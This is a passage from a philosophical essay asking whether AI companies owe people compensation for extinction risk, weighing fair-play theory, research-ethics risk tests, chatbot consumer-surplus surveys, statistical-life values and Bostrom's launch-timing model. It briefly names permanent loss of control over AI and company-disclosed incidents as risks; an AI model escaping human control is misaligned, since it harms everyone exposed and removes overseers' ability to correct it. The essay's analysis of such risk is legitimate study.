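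On this view, a person accepts a benefit only if she either tries to get it and succeeds, or takes it willingly and knowingly. This is easy to judge for benefits that Simmons calls "readily available", which people can avoid without inconvenience. A householder who asks the police to watch her house while she is away has accepted their help. Other benefits are "open", like the safety from ordinary police patrols, which she could avoid only by moving away. A person accepts an open benefit only if she knows that a cooperative scheme provides it and thinks it is worth the burdens the scheme places on her.

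Willie fails this test. He enjoys living in a tidy neighbourhood, but he would rather have an ugly one than spend his weekends gardening. His neighbours might call him a free rider, but Simmons compares him with Sam, a salesman who works in the same streets all day and enjoys them just as much. It would be laughable for the neighbours to make Sam weed the flower beds, and Willie has done no more than Sam to join their scheme.

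A chatbot is readily available, so its users resemble Jones more than Willie. But Jones knew what the well cost and who had paid for it. Suppose that digging it had also made the hillside above the houses unstable, and that his neighbours had told nobody. He would still owe his share of the digging costs, but it would be strange to say that he had accepted the risk of a landslide by drinking the water. If a company wants to treat the risk as something users accept in exchange for the chatbot, it at least has to tell them that.

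### Benefits that people can't do without

Klosko agrees that a benefit people can refuse creates a duty only if they accept it. He makes an exception for public goods that nobody can live decently without, such as national defence, the rule of law and protection from deadly infectious diseases. Nobody can accept or refuse these in the ordinary way. He thinks these goods can still create duties if they are worth the burden on the people who receive them, if we can presume everyone needs them, and if the scheme that provides them distributes benefits and burdens fairly.

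His contrasting example is a public radio station that asks listeners for $10 a month. Some listeners will think the station is worth less than that to them, and it can't easily prove them wrong. It might warn that it will close if everybody gives less, but people can live without it. The state may insist on Alicia's service because people need defence to survive.

For most people, a chatbot is more like the radio station than the army. Its makers can also refuse to supply it, so in Klosko's view users would have to accept it before they owed anything. AI that protected a whole population from a new pandemic would fit his exception much better, because everyone would need the protection and nobody could opt out. The people it protected might then have some duty to those who supplied it.

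It is less clear that this duty would include bearing an extinction risk without compensation. Some writers think people may choose what to give in return for a scheme's benefits. For instance, a runner might bake cakes for neighbours who clean the paths he uses. Similarly, someone protected by AI could offer money or help with testing instead of bearing the risk. Klosko rejects this freedom for indispensable goods, because people tend to overrate their own contributions and the scheme might collapse if everyone chose their own. He thinks citizens should decide by democratic vote what each of them must do. A company that decides for itself how much risk to impose can't appeal to this part of his view.

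Simmons has objected that Klosko's theory isn't really about fairness and depends on an unstated duty to help supply essential goods. Klosko's *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation* (2004) openly combines fairness with a natural duty of justice and a "common good" principle. Even a duty to help supply essential goods would justify withholding payment only if paying people would interrupt the supply. A windfall share is unlikely to interrupt it, since the money comes out of already enormous profits.

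### Four people who gain from AI

A translator who subscribes to a chatbot for $20 a month has clearly accepted a benefit, since she chose it and can cancel whenever she likes. But she already pays for that benefit, and accepting a service is different from consenting to a risk of catastrophe.

An insurance clerk whose employer requires him to use AI is harder to classify. He could avoid the software only by giving up his job, which makes its benefits open in Simmons's sense. If he likes the software and would have chosen it anyway, he may have accepted those benefits. If he would rather work the old way, he has only received them, even if the software gets him home an hour earlier. His employer has accepted the benefits in either case, but an employer can't accept a risk of death on its staff's behalf by signing a software contract.

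A patient who doesn't know that AI helped find her drug has accepted the drug but not a benefit from AI, because accepting a benefit means taking it knowingly. Once her doctor tells her about the AI, she takes the remaining pills knowingly, but she has little real choice if she would die without them. Klosko's exception doesn't cover her either, because a drug that saves one patient isn't a public good.

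The claim that people have accepted AI's benefits is weakest for someone like a bus driver who never uses AI but earns more because it has made his city richer. He did nothing to get the raise and may not know where it came from. Simmons imagines someone who makes a lot of money from a cooperative scheme and sends expensive presents to relatives. He thinks it would be absurd to say the relatives must now do their part in the scheme. The bus driver has even less connection with AI development than the relatives have with the scheme.

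### What would settle the dispute

Only the translator, and perhaps the clerk, could be said to have accepted anything from AI. The disagreement between Simmons and Klosko about whether acceptance is necessary therefore matters mainly for benefits that reach everyone, such as protection from pandemics. Settling it for AI would require knowing whether people could live decently without those benefits and whether a safer project could have supplied them. If a safer project could have supplied them a year or two later, the extra risk results from haste, and even people who badly needed the benefits have no evident duty to bear it without compensation. If only the risky project could have supplied them, the risk is more like Alicia's military service.

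Even then, someone would have to assign the burden fairly. Suppose a government published the risks, put the project to a vote and promised everyone a share of the profits. A man who voted against it and then used its products every day would be in much the same position as Jones, and he would have a weak case for demanding a larger share than everyone else.

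## Which benefits belong to the activity that creates the risk

Comparing a hasty AI project with a safer one requires deciding what counts as one project. A company that trains a powerful new model may also run a chatbot on an older model and offer scientists a tool for finding drugs. How much the girl has gained from the activity that endangers her depends on which of these the activity includes.

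### Four ways to draw the system

Hansson doesn't say how wide a social system for risk-taking can be. His example of two factories shows only that it can be wider than a single factory. On a different problem, he points out that officials can group decisions in many ways, and that the grouping may change what they decide. They might give protecting workers from radiation one priority when they consider it with other sources of radiation, and a different priority when they consider it with other dangers at work.

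The girl's case shows how much the grouping matters. Suppose five AI companies each train powerful models, and each company's training is as bad for her as losing $600 a year. One company supplies her chatbot, which is worth $60 a year to her. Another supplied the tool that led to her antibiotic, worth $90. Older technologies, such as buses and power stations, expose her to risks as bad as losing $1,000 a year and give her benefits worth $20,000.

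| System | Risk to her | Benefits to her | Left of her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of new models by the chatbot company | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| Everything the chatbot company does | $600 | $60 | $540 |
| The AI industry | $3,000 | $150 | $2,850 |
| The whole technological economy | $4,000 | $20,150 | $0 |

Counting only training gives her no benefit, because a new model is no use to her until somebody releases it. Counting everything the company does adds the benefit of the chatbot. Counting the whole industry adds the benefit of the antibiotic, but also the risks from four more companies. If the five companies split the remaining $2,850 equally, each owes her $570, which is slightly more than the company that gave her the chatbot would owe if it were counted alone. Her claim disappears only when the count includes the whole economy.

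That last system is too broad to be a useful test. Its benefits exceed its risks by more than $16,000, so a firm could poison her well, causing her $5,000 of harm a year, and still say the system works to her advantage. The firm could cite the benefits of electricity and clean water to justify almost any new danger. Hansson's demand for a fair share would rule out some of these cases, but perhaps not a poison that harmed everybody equally.

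His factory example suggests a better limit. A benefit plausibly belongs to a risky activity only if people would lose it when the activity stopped. Anna is exposed to emissions from making a product that Ben uses, and he would lose that product if her local factory closed. The girl's electricity doesn't depend on AI training in this way, so she would still have light to read by if the training stopped.

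Engineers sometimes define the system much more narrowly. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) sets out a template for defending the use of one AI system in one place, such as a robo-taxi service in a city centre. The operator would have to show who gains from the taxis, who bears the remaining risk, and that nobody affected could reasonably object to the balance. This works well for taxis, since many of the pedestrians they might hit can also ride in them, but less well for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. Tutoring, translation and reading X-rays could each pass such a test without anyone assessing the training that made them all possible.

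### Credit for another company's products

A defender of one company may cite everything "AI" has done for the girl, including the antibiotic that another company's tool helped to find. If all five companies counted the antibiotic, they would together subtract $450 from what they owe her, even though it is worth $90. Each benefit can count only once, and the obvious rule is to credit whoever supplied it.

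That rule is too simple when companies build on each other's work. Suppose the chatbot company published a method, and the second company used it to build the tool. The antibiotic wouldn't exist without both companies, so each can say the whole $90 depends on its contribution. They might split the credit equally or in proportion to what each spent, but no formula is clearly right. The split matters little to the girl, because the total deduction is $90 either way.

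She should care if one of the contributors put her at no risk. Suppose a university built the tool using a small model trained only on molecular data. The university has done her some good and owes her nothing for risk, so there is no debt for its share of the $90 to reduce. The AI companies can't subtract that share from what they owe her. Otherwise, dangerous companies would owe less whenever harmless researchers did more good.

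The question is harder when both activities belong to one company. It might train frontier models, the most capable ones, and also run a harmless drug laboratory. Its shareholders pay for both, so they may feel entitled to count the laboratory's medicines as offsetting the risk from the models. Doctors who do research on their patients have faced a very similar argument.

### The package deal in medical research

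Doctors who test a new treatment usually also do things that don't help their patients, such as taking extra blood samples. A research ethics committee has to decide beforehand whether the risks are acceptable. Levine (2002), in *International Codes of Research Ethics*, describes an error he calls the "fallacy of the package deal". People commit it when they class a whole study as therapeutic because one part might help the patients, then judge the other parts by the lenient standard for treatment.

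Levine describes trials of clot-dissolving drugs in which doctors repeatedly examined the heart arteries of patients who medically needed only one such examination. In another trial he describes, doctors took liver biopsies just to disguise which patients were getting a placebo. He argues that the standards for treatment couldn't justify these procedures, though he doesn't claim they were unethical. Since the early 1980s, American regulations have classed individual procedures, rather than whole studies, as beneficial or not.

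Charles Weijer and Paul Miller turned this idea into a method called component analysis, which Bernabe, van Thiel and colleagues (2012) explain in *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees*. A research ethics committee first separates procedures that researchers have good reason to think may benefit the patient from those that only answer a scientific question. A potentially beneficial procedure must meet the standard of clinical equipoise, which requires honest disagreement among experts about which treatment is best. A purely scientific procedure must carry as little risk as good research allows, and the knowledge must be worth the risk that remains.

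Wendler and Franklin Miller, who is not the Miller of component analysis, think the first step is a mistake. Their paper *Assessing research risks systematically* compares two studies in which people with depression go without their drugs for the same length of time. One takes brain scans to learn about the illness, and the other tests a treatment against no treatment. Component analysis could allow the first study and forbid the second, even if the risks and the value of the knowledge were identical.

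They proposed the net risks test instead in 2007. Researchers first remove any risk they can avoid. The committee then takes three steps:

1. It compares each procedure's risks and benefits for the participant with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing. A procedure that is worse for her than an available alternative poses a net risk.
2. It checks that each net risk is not excessive and that the knowledge gained is worth it.
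3. It adds up the net risks of the whole study and checks that the total is not excessive either.

Suppose a study gives patients a new treatment that looks as good as the usual one, followed by a scan purely for research. The treatment poses no net risk, but the scan does because it exposes patients to some radiation without benefiting them, and the treatment's benefits can't offset the scan's risk.

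Weijer's side replied in *Refuting the Net Risks Test* (2007), which argues that the new test fails all five requirements for a workable alternative, including protecting participants and explaining how doctors may offer trials to their own patients. But under both methods, the benefit of one procedure doesn't normally justify the risk of another, and this is the point that matters most for AI. *The Merits of Procedure-Level Risk-Benefit Assessment* recommends both methods over the conventional approach, which can overlook some net risks.

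The two approaches differ on whether intentions matter. Component analysis considers the purpose or justification for a procedure, whereas Wendler and Miller consider its possible effects. They note that a research scan of a healthy volunteer occasionally finds a treatable brain tumour, which is a benefit even though nobody was looking for one. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can benefit the girl even if the company built it only to make money. The profit motive alone is therefore not enough to exclude that benefit from the calculation, although this doesn't answer de Greiff's objection that the company never gave her the chatbot as compensation.

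### Payments to research subjects

Research volunteers are often paid, and they may weigh the money when deciding whether to join a study, but the committee that decides whether to approve the study should not weigh it against the risk. FDA's *Payment and Reimbursement to Research Subjects* (2018), non-binding guidance from the American drug regulator, classes payment as a recruitment incentive, not a benefit. The US health department, HHS, also tells committees not to treat payment as offsetting risk. But in 2013 it revised its advice to make clear that volunteers may consider the money themselves, and that the payment may include compensation for risk.

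Some people find this inconsistent. Wendler, in *Risk-Benefit Judgments in Clinical Research*, imagines a study that pays volunteers $100 for a biopsy but leaves them to buy $100 of antibiotics if the wound gets infected. Most commentators count the possible bill as a risk but don't count the certain payment as a benefit. *The ethical anatomy of payment for research participants* observes that volunteers treat the money as a benefit, and cites Wertheimer as someone who rejects the standard rule. The rule still has a practical justification. If money counted, a sponsor could get a study approved, however dangerous, by paying enough, and the people who accepted would mostly be those who needed the money.

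If the research rule applied to AI, a windfall share couldn't make an unacceptable training run acceptable, though the company might still owe the money. This is stricter than Hansson's view, on which a large enough share could make the arrangement fair. The research rule also assumes a volunteer who can turn down the study and its fee. The girl can't refuse the risk from AI, so she never gets to decide whether the payment makes it worth taking.

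### The method applied to AI

The net risks test would treat the company's chatbot, its drug-finding tool and its training of a more powerful model as separate components. Suppose the first two endanger the girl very little. She is better off with them, so they pose no net risk. Most of the extinction risk comes from training and using the new model, and neither her chemistry lessons nor her recovery depends on that model. The company could offset that risk only with benefits the new model might bring her later.

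Separating the components can also help a company. *The ethical analysis of risk in intensive care unit research* suggests that a general belief in the "serious risk" of such research may be delaying trials, and recommends component analysis as a better way to judge them. Similarly, the danger of a new model is not a reason to oppose an older one that helps teenagers with chemistry, and a government could restrict only the new model.

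If the new model still posed a net risk after its own likely benefits were counted, a committee would ask whether that risk was excessive. For people who can't consent, research rules generally allow at most slightly more than minimal risk, and many regulations define minimal risk by the dangers of daily life. The girl is sixteen, and nobody has asked for her agreement or her parents' permission. Even a 1 percent chance of human extinction would far exceed the limit for her. Consenting adults may accept more risk, and there is no agreed maximum. But *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* holds that researchers may not offer even a willing adult a place in a trial that would predictably kill him, however valuable the results.

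These limits come from research, where a committee can reject a study and most people's lives go on as before. AI's defenders can reply that rejecting a powerful model might lead to millions of deaths it could have prevented. The test does allow benefits to society to justify a net risk that isn't excessive, but it counts them as a reason to go ahead, not as compensation for the girl.

The third step matters because AI has several developers. If each of five companies created an independent 0.5 percent chance of extinction, the combined chance would be about 2.5 percent. A regulator who assessed each company separately might approve them all. Wendler and Miller designed the step for a patient who has many small procedures in one study, but the same reasoning applies to a person whom several companies endanger. The regulator should subtract each component's benefits from its risks, then add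 up the remaining risks.

Somebody also has to choose the components, and a company would naturally choose the grouping that makes it look best. Bernabe and colleagues criticise both research methods for failing to separate four jobs: describing the risks and benefits, judging how much they matter, reducing the risks, and making the final decision. They think a drug's sponsor is well placed to do the first job, because it knows the drug, but that the authorities should make their own judgment and see where it differs from the sponsor's. An AI company could likewise list its activities and who gains from each, and leave a regulator to decide which activities to weigh together.

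### Whether the parts can be separated

A risky procedure with no benefit of its own is sometimes part of something beneficial. Wendler gives the example of an experimental cancer treatment that requires a biopsy first. Patients who refuse the biopsy can't have the treatment, so it would be odd to judge the biopsy on its own. In other cases, the treatment would work without a biopsy, but researchers need one afterwards to learn how well it worked. Rid and Wendler's later version of the net risks test, as Bernabe and colleagues describe it, has a separate step for asking whether the benefits of other procedures justify a net risk. The ban on package deals is therefore clearest when someone adds an unrelated danger to a useful treatment.

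Component analysis is also hard to apply to cluster trials, in which researchers assign whole groups, such as villages or hospitals, to one treatment or another. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* finds it unclear how the method applies there. A powerful AI model affects whole populations too, so a method that works for blood tests may not work for AI.

A company could argue that training is like a biopsy and the chatbot is like the treatment it makes possible. This is true of past training, because nobody could have made the girl's chatbot without training the model behind it. Someone who favours netting can therefore reasonably subtract the chatbot's value from her claim for the risk of that training. But she doesn't need the next model to keep using the chatbot she has.

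However, the company may need the chatbot to build its next model, because revenue from users helps pay for training. This links the two activities, but it doesn't let the company count the chatbot's benefits against the risk from the next model. If the man with the shed sold his neighbour eggs and spent the money on fireworks, he couldn't claim that the eggs made up for the fireworks, and she might reasonably stop buying from him.

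The company's stronger reply is that a chatbot business can't survive without new models. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, of which $8 covers the cost of answering her questions and $12 goes towards the next model. The company could stop training and charge her $8. But if a competitor soon offered a much better model for $20, many subscribers would leave, and the old service might close. So one company may be unable to keep running its chatbot without training new models, but the industry as a whole might still be able to, because if every company stopped training at once, no competitor would have a better model to offer.

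Events so far give some support to each side. Companies sell access to many of the powerful models they train, so the services people use often run on the frontier models themselves. But some of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 happened during model testing, not in consumer services. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause also covered running OpenAI's most capable models with outside tools. OpenAI evidently thought that both training and using those models could be dangerous.

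It may therefore be more useful to separate the most capable models from the rest, whatever people are doing with them. An older chatbot that explains chemistry falls on the safe side, while a new model that runs a laboratory by itself may not. A pause can't yet show whether services could last without further training, because a model doesn't become useless in a few weeks and investors who expect training to resume may keep paying for a service. The case for separating the girl's present benefits from the next model is strong in the short run but much less certain over ten years.

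### Comparing the risk with what would have happened instead

People may have had some of the risky activity's benefits even without it. Under American research rules, committees must ignore the benefits of any treatment that patients would receive outside the study. Wendler and Miller describe a study that uses an older drug, which does patients more good than harm. The study still poses a net risk if it prevents them from taking a newer drug that causes less nausea. A company may similarly overstate the benefits of its chatbot by comparing it with no chatbot at all instead of with what people would otherwise use.

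Soares raised the same problem when he asked whether a company should get credit only for the value that depended on it.

Suppose the translator who pays for a chatbot gets $800 a year of value from AI beyond what she pays, or $8,000 over ten years, and the risk over that time is as bad for her as losing $6,000. A more careful developer would have exposed her to a risk only as bad as losing $2,000, and could have done so either by releasing the same products a year later or by releasing them now and charging her $5 a month more.

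| Baseline | Extra risk | Extra benefit | Owed after netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | $6,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| The same AI a year later, from a more careful developer | $4,000 | $800 | $3,200 |
| The same AI now, from a more careful developer at a higher price | $4,000 | $600 | $3,400 |

Compared with a world without advanced AI, she has gained more than enough to cancel her claim. Compared with a one-year delay, she has gained only the first year's $800, which cuts the offset by nine-tenths. The risk that counts against the company also falls, but only by a third. If the comparison is with the careful supplier, she has gained only a $600 discount by using the careless one, so there is even less to subtract from her claim.

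The company must use the same baseline for risks and benefits. If it measured the risk against careful development and the benefits against no AI, it would subtract $8,000 of benefits from $4,000 of risk and conclude that the translator had gained $4,000 overall. The translator would make the opposite mistake if she claimed the full $6,000 of risk and counted only $800 of benefits. A delay can also harm some people far more than it harms her, as Bostrom's comparison with ordinary mortality implies. For example, a patient who would die within the year would not benefit from a cure that arrived later.

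These figures don't show which baseline is right. Wendler distinguishes the alternative people can expect from the one that would be appropriate. His example is research on children living in homes with lead paint. If researchers move them to homes from which workers have removed only some of the lead, the study benefits the children compared with how they would otherwise have lived, but harms them compared with living in homes with no lead.

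If an AI company had not built its model, a competitor might have built much the same one. The company could then say that it adds almost no risk, but it would also have to admit that it adds almost no benefit, since the competitor would have supplied the chatbot too. If all five companies made this argument, none of them would owe the girl anything, even though together they impose $3,000 of risk on her every year. It makes more sense to ask what would happen if they all behaved differently, then divide the debt among them.

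An appropriate alternative still has to be possible. Levine discusses trials in poor countries of a short, cheap course of the drug AZT, meant to stop pregnant women from passing HIV to their babies. Critics condemned the trials as unethical, and on one reading of the international rules, researchers had to provide the best treatment available anywhere. The full course used in rich countries cut transmission by about two-thirds, but its drugs cost about $800 per woman, roughly eighty times what many sub-Saharan African countries spent per person on health care in a year. It also required intravenous drugs, which most of the clinics couldn't give. Levine concludes that the better treatment was unavailable to most of these women, which is why researchers needed to find a cheaper one.

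AI companies might say that they likewise can't develop AI more slowly, because their competitors won't wait. This could be true for a single company. But the researchers in the AZT trials hadn't made the countries poor, whereas the pressure on each AI company comes largely from the others. Governments could also require all of them to slow down, although a government might doubt that foreign developers would comply. If the companies could slow down together, the girl can compare what she has gained from the industry with what slower and safer AI would have given her, and most of the offset disappears. If they couldn't, the comparison with no AI becomes more reasonable, and her benefits offset more of her claim.

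## How the benefits compare in size with the risk

Whichever baseline is right, the comparison requires measuring both the benefits and the risk. The earlier figures for the girl, such as $60 a year for the chatbot and $600 a year for the risk, were only examples. Economists have surveyed Americans about what chatbots are worth to them, and governments publish monetary values for small risks of death. If the typical AI researcher's estimate of the danger is roughly right, $600 a year is much too low for the risk.

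### What users say chatbots are worth

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and all similar tools for a month in return for money. The survey offered each person one amount, picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. Someone who refuses $50 must value a month of AI at more than $50. The economists could therefore estimate what the tools are worth to users from the share who accepted each amount, without asking anyone to name a price. A person who gives up a tool also stops paying for it, so the smallest payment she would accept equals her consumer surplus.

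In March 2026 the average user would have wanted $124.50 to go without AI for a month. With 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. The total grew after March because the number of users rose, even though the value per user fell slightly.

The average overstates what most people gain, because some users value the tools very highly. Half of the users in March would have given them up for about $11 a month, or $137 a year. According to slides by Collis on an earlier estimate, for 2024, about 44 percent of users would have given up AI for a month for $1, while 12 percent would have refused $400.

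The survey question was hypothetical, and people may answer differently when the money is real. The estimate could also be too low. In the March survey, 12 percent of users refused even $500, but the calculation caps the value of a month of AI at that amount. Losing AI for a year might also harm someone more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month.

Another difficulty is that the survey asks how much each person would want to be paid to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might ask for $100 mainly because her classmates would get ahead of her, though none of them would miss the tool if nobody had it. Adding up such answers overstates what the students have gained as a group.

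Users seem to get most of the value. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson compare a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024 with about $7 billion of American revenue for the leading companies. On those figures, users received about 93 percent of the combined total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite William Nordhaus, who found in 2004 that innovators had captured around 3 percent of the social gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century.

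A defender of AI companies can argue from this history that a company's profits greatly understate its benefit to the public. But if companies keep so small a share of the gains, giving away part of their windfall profits could add only a little to what the public receives. If AI companies kept 3 percent of the gains and gave away a tenth of that, the public would receive another 0.3 percent of the gains. The money would matter mostly to people who had gained little from AI in other ways.

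### Growth

The effects of generative AI on growth are harder to see. Studies of particular jobs have found that AI helps workers finish tasks faster or do them better. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that official output and productivity figures do not yet fully reflect these gains. They say such gains often lag behind the adoption of a new general-purpose technology because firms have to reorganise around it.

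Economic growth from AI could still become a larger benefit than chatbots. The United States produces about $85,000 per person each year. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth, output per person would be about $850 higher after one year and $7,000 higher after eight. This gain would partly overlap with the surplus in the survey, since nearly half of the users said they used AI for work and may have considered their pay when they answered.

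### The price of a small risk of death

To compare these sums with a risk, economists use the **value of a statistical life**, the rate at which people trade money against small changes in their risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year. Together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life in this example is $10 million.

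Current official figures are higher. The US health department's central estimate is $14.1 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*), and the transport department uses $14.2 million. At $14 million, the price of a 1 percent risk of death is $140,000, so a benefit of $500 a year offsets an added risk of about 1 in 28,000 a year. The average user's surplus of about $1,494 a year offsets an annual risk of 1 in 9,400, while the median user's $137 offsets only about 1 in 100,000.

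### How large the danger might be

Estimates of AI risk differ widely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The survey came out in 2024, before today's models existed. Existential risk also includes catastrophes that might leave people alive, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. Jones uses 1 percent over the next decade or two for his own calculations.

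Other estimates are far above or below these figures. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it soon. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper, notes that some experts put the risk of extinction from AI as low as the risk from asteroids. The chance that an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation will hit the Earth in any given year is roughly 1 in 700,000.

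The table prices four levels of risk at $14 million per statistical life. It spreads the larger risks evenly over twenty years and assumes the catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Risk of death from AI | Price per person per year | Share covered by the average user's surplus | Share covered by the median user's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 700,000 a year | $20 | All of it | All of it |
| 1% over twenty years | $7,000 | 21% | 2% |
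| 5% over twenty years | $35,000 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10% over twenty years | $70,000 | 2% | 0.2% |

Someone who favours netting benefits against claims and thinks AI is about as dangerous as asteroids can say that nearly every regular user has already been compensated. If the risk is 1 percent, even the average user is still owed most of her claim, and the median user's benefits barely reduce hers. The average user's benefits equal her claim at a risk of about 1 in 470 over twenty years.

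The benefits may grow, but they are still much smaller than the cost of the risk. For 340 million Americans, a 1 percent risk spread over twenty years costs $2.4 trillion a year, thirteen times the surplus in July 2026. New users can't close that gap, because 56 percent of American adults already used generative AI by late 2025, so the value per user would have to rise several times over. The survey couldn't measure a surplus that large. If every American between 18 and 64 refused $500, its estimate would be only about $1.2 trillion. In the example above, eight years of faster growth could cover the cost of the risk if the extra output reached everyone equally.

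Medical benefits are easier to compare with the risk because a treatment and a catastrophe both change a person's chance of dying, so neither needs a price. A 1 percent risk over twenty years of a catastrophe that kills everyone adds about 1 in 2,000 to each person's chance of dying each year. To offset that for eight billion people, AI medicine would have to prevent four million of the about 62 million deaths that occur each year.

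A trial can count towards the four million only if it follows patients long enough to compare deaths. Finding more tumours with software isn't enough, because doctors might have found some of them later and still cured them, and others might never have become dangerous. Bostrom doubts that even systems close to superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach enough people to matter.

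At these valuations, making AI safer can be worth far more than any product a company could give away. Cutting a 1 percent risk by a tenth is worth $14,000 to each person. Jones, who uses a value of $10 million per life, concludes that spending at least 1 percent of national output every year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. But he finds little reason to spend when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

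### Limits of the price

The value of a statistical life is estimated from how people value small risks. EPA warns that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. A woman who would pay $140 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk doesn't have the $1.4 million it would take to avoid a 1 in 10 risk at the same rate. If a company had to buy her agreement to that risk, she might refuse any sum, since the money would be no use to her if she died. So for a risk of 5 or 10 percent, a value of $14 million per statistical life is probably too low.

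The comparison also favours the companies because it values the benefit and the risk differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured what people would accept to give up their chatbots, while EPA's example uses what people would pay to be safer. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The girl had her safety before the companies endangered it, just as the users had their chatbots, so a consistent comparison would use the amount she would accept to give some of it up. If people demanded three times as much as they would pay, a 1 percent risk over twenty years would be valued at $21,000 a year instead of $7,000.

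The value of a statistical life also depends on income. Chevalier reports that European estimates are about half as high as American ones, in line with Europe's lower output per person. If the value fell in proportion to income everywhere, it would be $1.4 million for a villager with a tenth of the average American's income, and a company would owe her a tenth of what it owed the average American for the same danger. A poor country may have good reason to use its own figure when deciding how much taxpayers' money to spend on safer roads. That reason doesn't apply to a foreign company that endangers the country's people, because the company isn't spending their money.

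It is also uncertain whether extinction is as bad as the sum of everyone's deaths. Chevalier tests this assumption against American spending on asteroids. She estimates that NASA's work since 2015 cost at most $3 billion and halved the chance that an asteroid would devastate the United States. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 83,000. The government therefore paid around $750,000 per expected life saved, a tenth of the figure Jones uses for a comparable period.

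Chevalier suggests that people may really mind extinction less than the sum of individual deaths, or that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Neither explanation does much to reduce what AI companies owe, because they impose the risk from AI, whereas NASA did not create the risk from asteroids. Similarly, a man who spends nothing to protect his neighbour from lightning can still owe her full compensation for the danger from his fireworks.

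Jones points out that a 10 percent chance of extinction and the certain death of a random tenth of the population give each person the same chance of dying, yet many people instinctively think the two are not equivalent.

### The chance of a much longer life

The future benefits of AI could be much larger than those people have received so far. Bostrom's surgery comparison rests on a calculation of life expectancy. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, roughly a world life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent of people would die each year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

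Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it gives people more expected years than never launching it if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 20 extra years, they would have 60 instead of 40, and the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If a successful launch instead had only a 1 in 100 chance of leading to the 1,400-year lifespan and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, people could expect about 54 years after a success, and the limit would be about 25 percent. Anyone who thinks 25 percent is still too high must therefore object to something in the argument besides Bostrom's optimism about medicine.

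Bostrom also asks how long to delay launch while safety improves. If the risk is 50 percent today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait by his formula is about nine years, when the risk will have fallen to 19 percent. Another year would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. The gain from waiting would therefore no longer exceed the loss.

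That constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year makes waiting look worse than it is. It gives people the right average lifespan but puts too many of their deaths in the next few years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At 0.8 percent, the same formula implies waiting until the risk falls to about 6 percent. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so for a launch ten or twenty years from now, the right level of risk to accept is probably between 6 and 19 percent.

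Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, though he treats it as an even bargain in his simplest model. When he counts each extra year of life for less than the one before, the best delays become somewhat longer. In his later models, he assumes that researchers will learn much about safety once they have a working system to study. The best course in these models is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full release. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret military projects.

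### What Bostrom's model leaves out

Bostrom's calculation covers only people who are alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this restriction striking because Bostrom did much to draw attention to the interests of future generations. Bostrom says he is leaving those interests for later work. Häggström thinks saying so isn't enough, because a policymaker may act on the calculation before the later work exists.

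Häggström also complains that the model replaces people's actual preferences with years of healthy life. He expects that most ordinary people would reject as absurd even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, and Bostrom can reply that people often misjudge their own interests. But a defender of AI companies can't easily use that reply and also rely on estimates of the consumer surplus from chatbots, which come entirely from what people say they would accept. Anyone who treats those answers as evidence that AI benefits users should also count users' answers about risk.

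Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the support of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority vote would help determine whether the companies may go ahead, but not how much they owe the people who voted no.

Taking future generations into account doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers an AI that would make everyone immensely rich. When he gives the distant future more weight, the highest acceptable risk of extinction falls from about 7 percent to 3 percent, because there is more to lose. But if the AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to about 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. That version assumes the birth rate stays the same, so longer lives also increase the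 population. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself would set a lower limit.

### Why wealth justifies less risk than health

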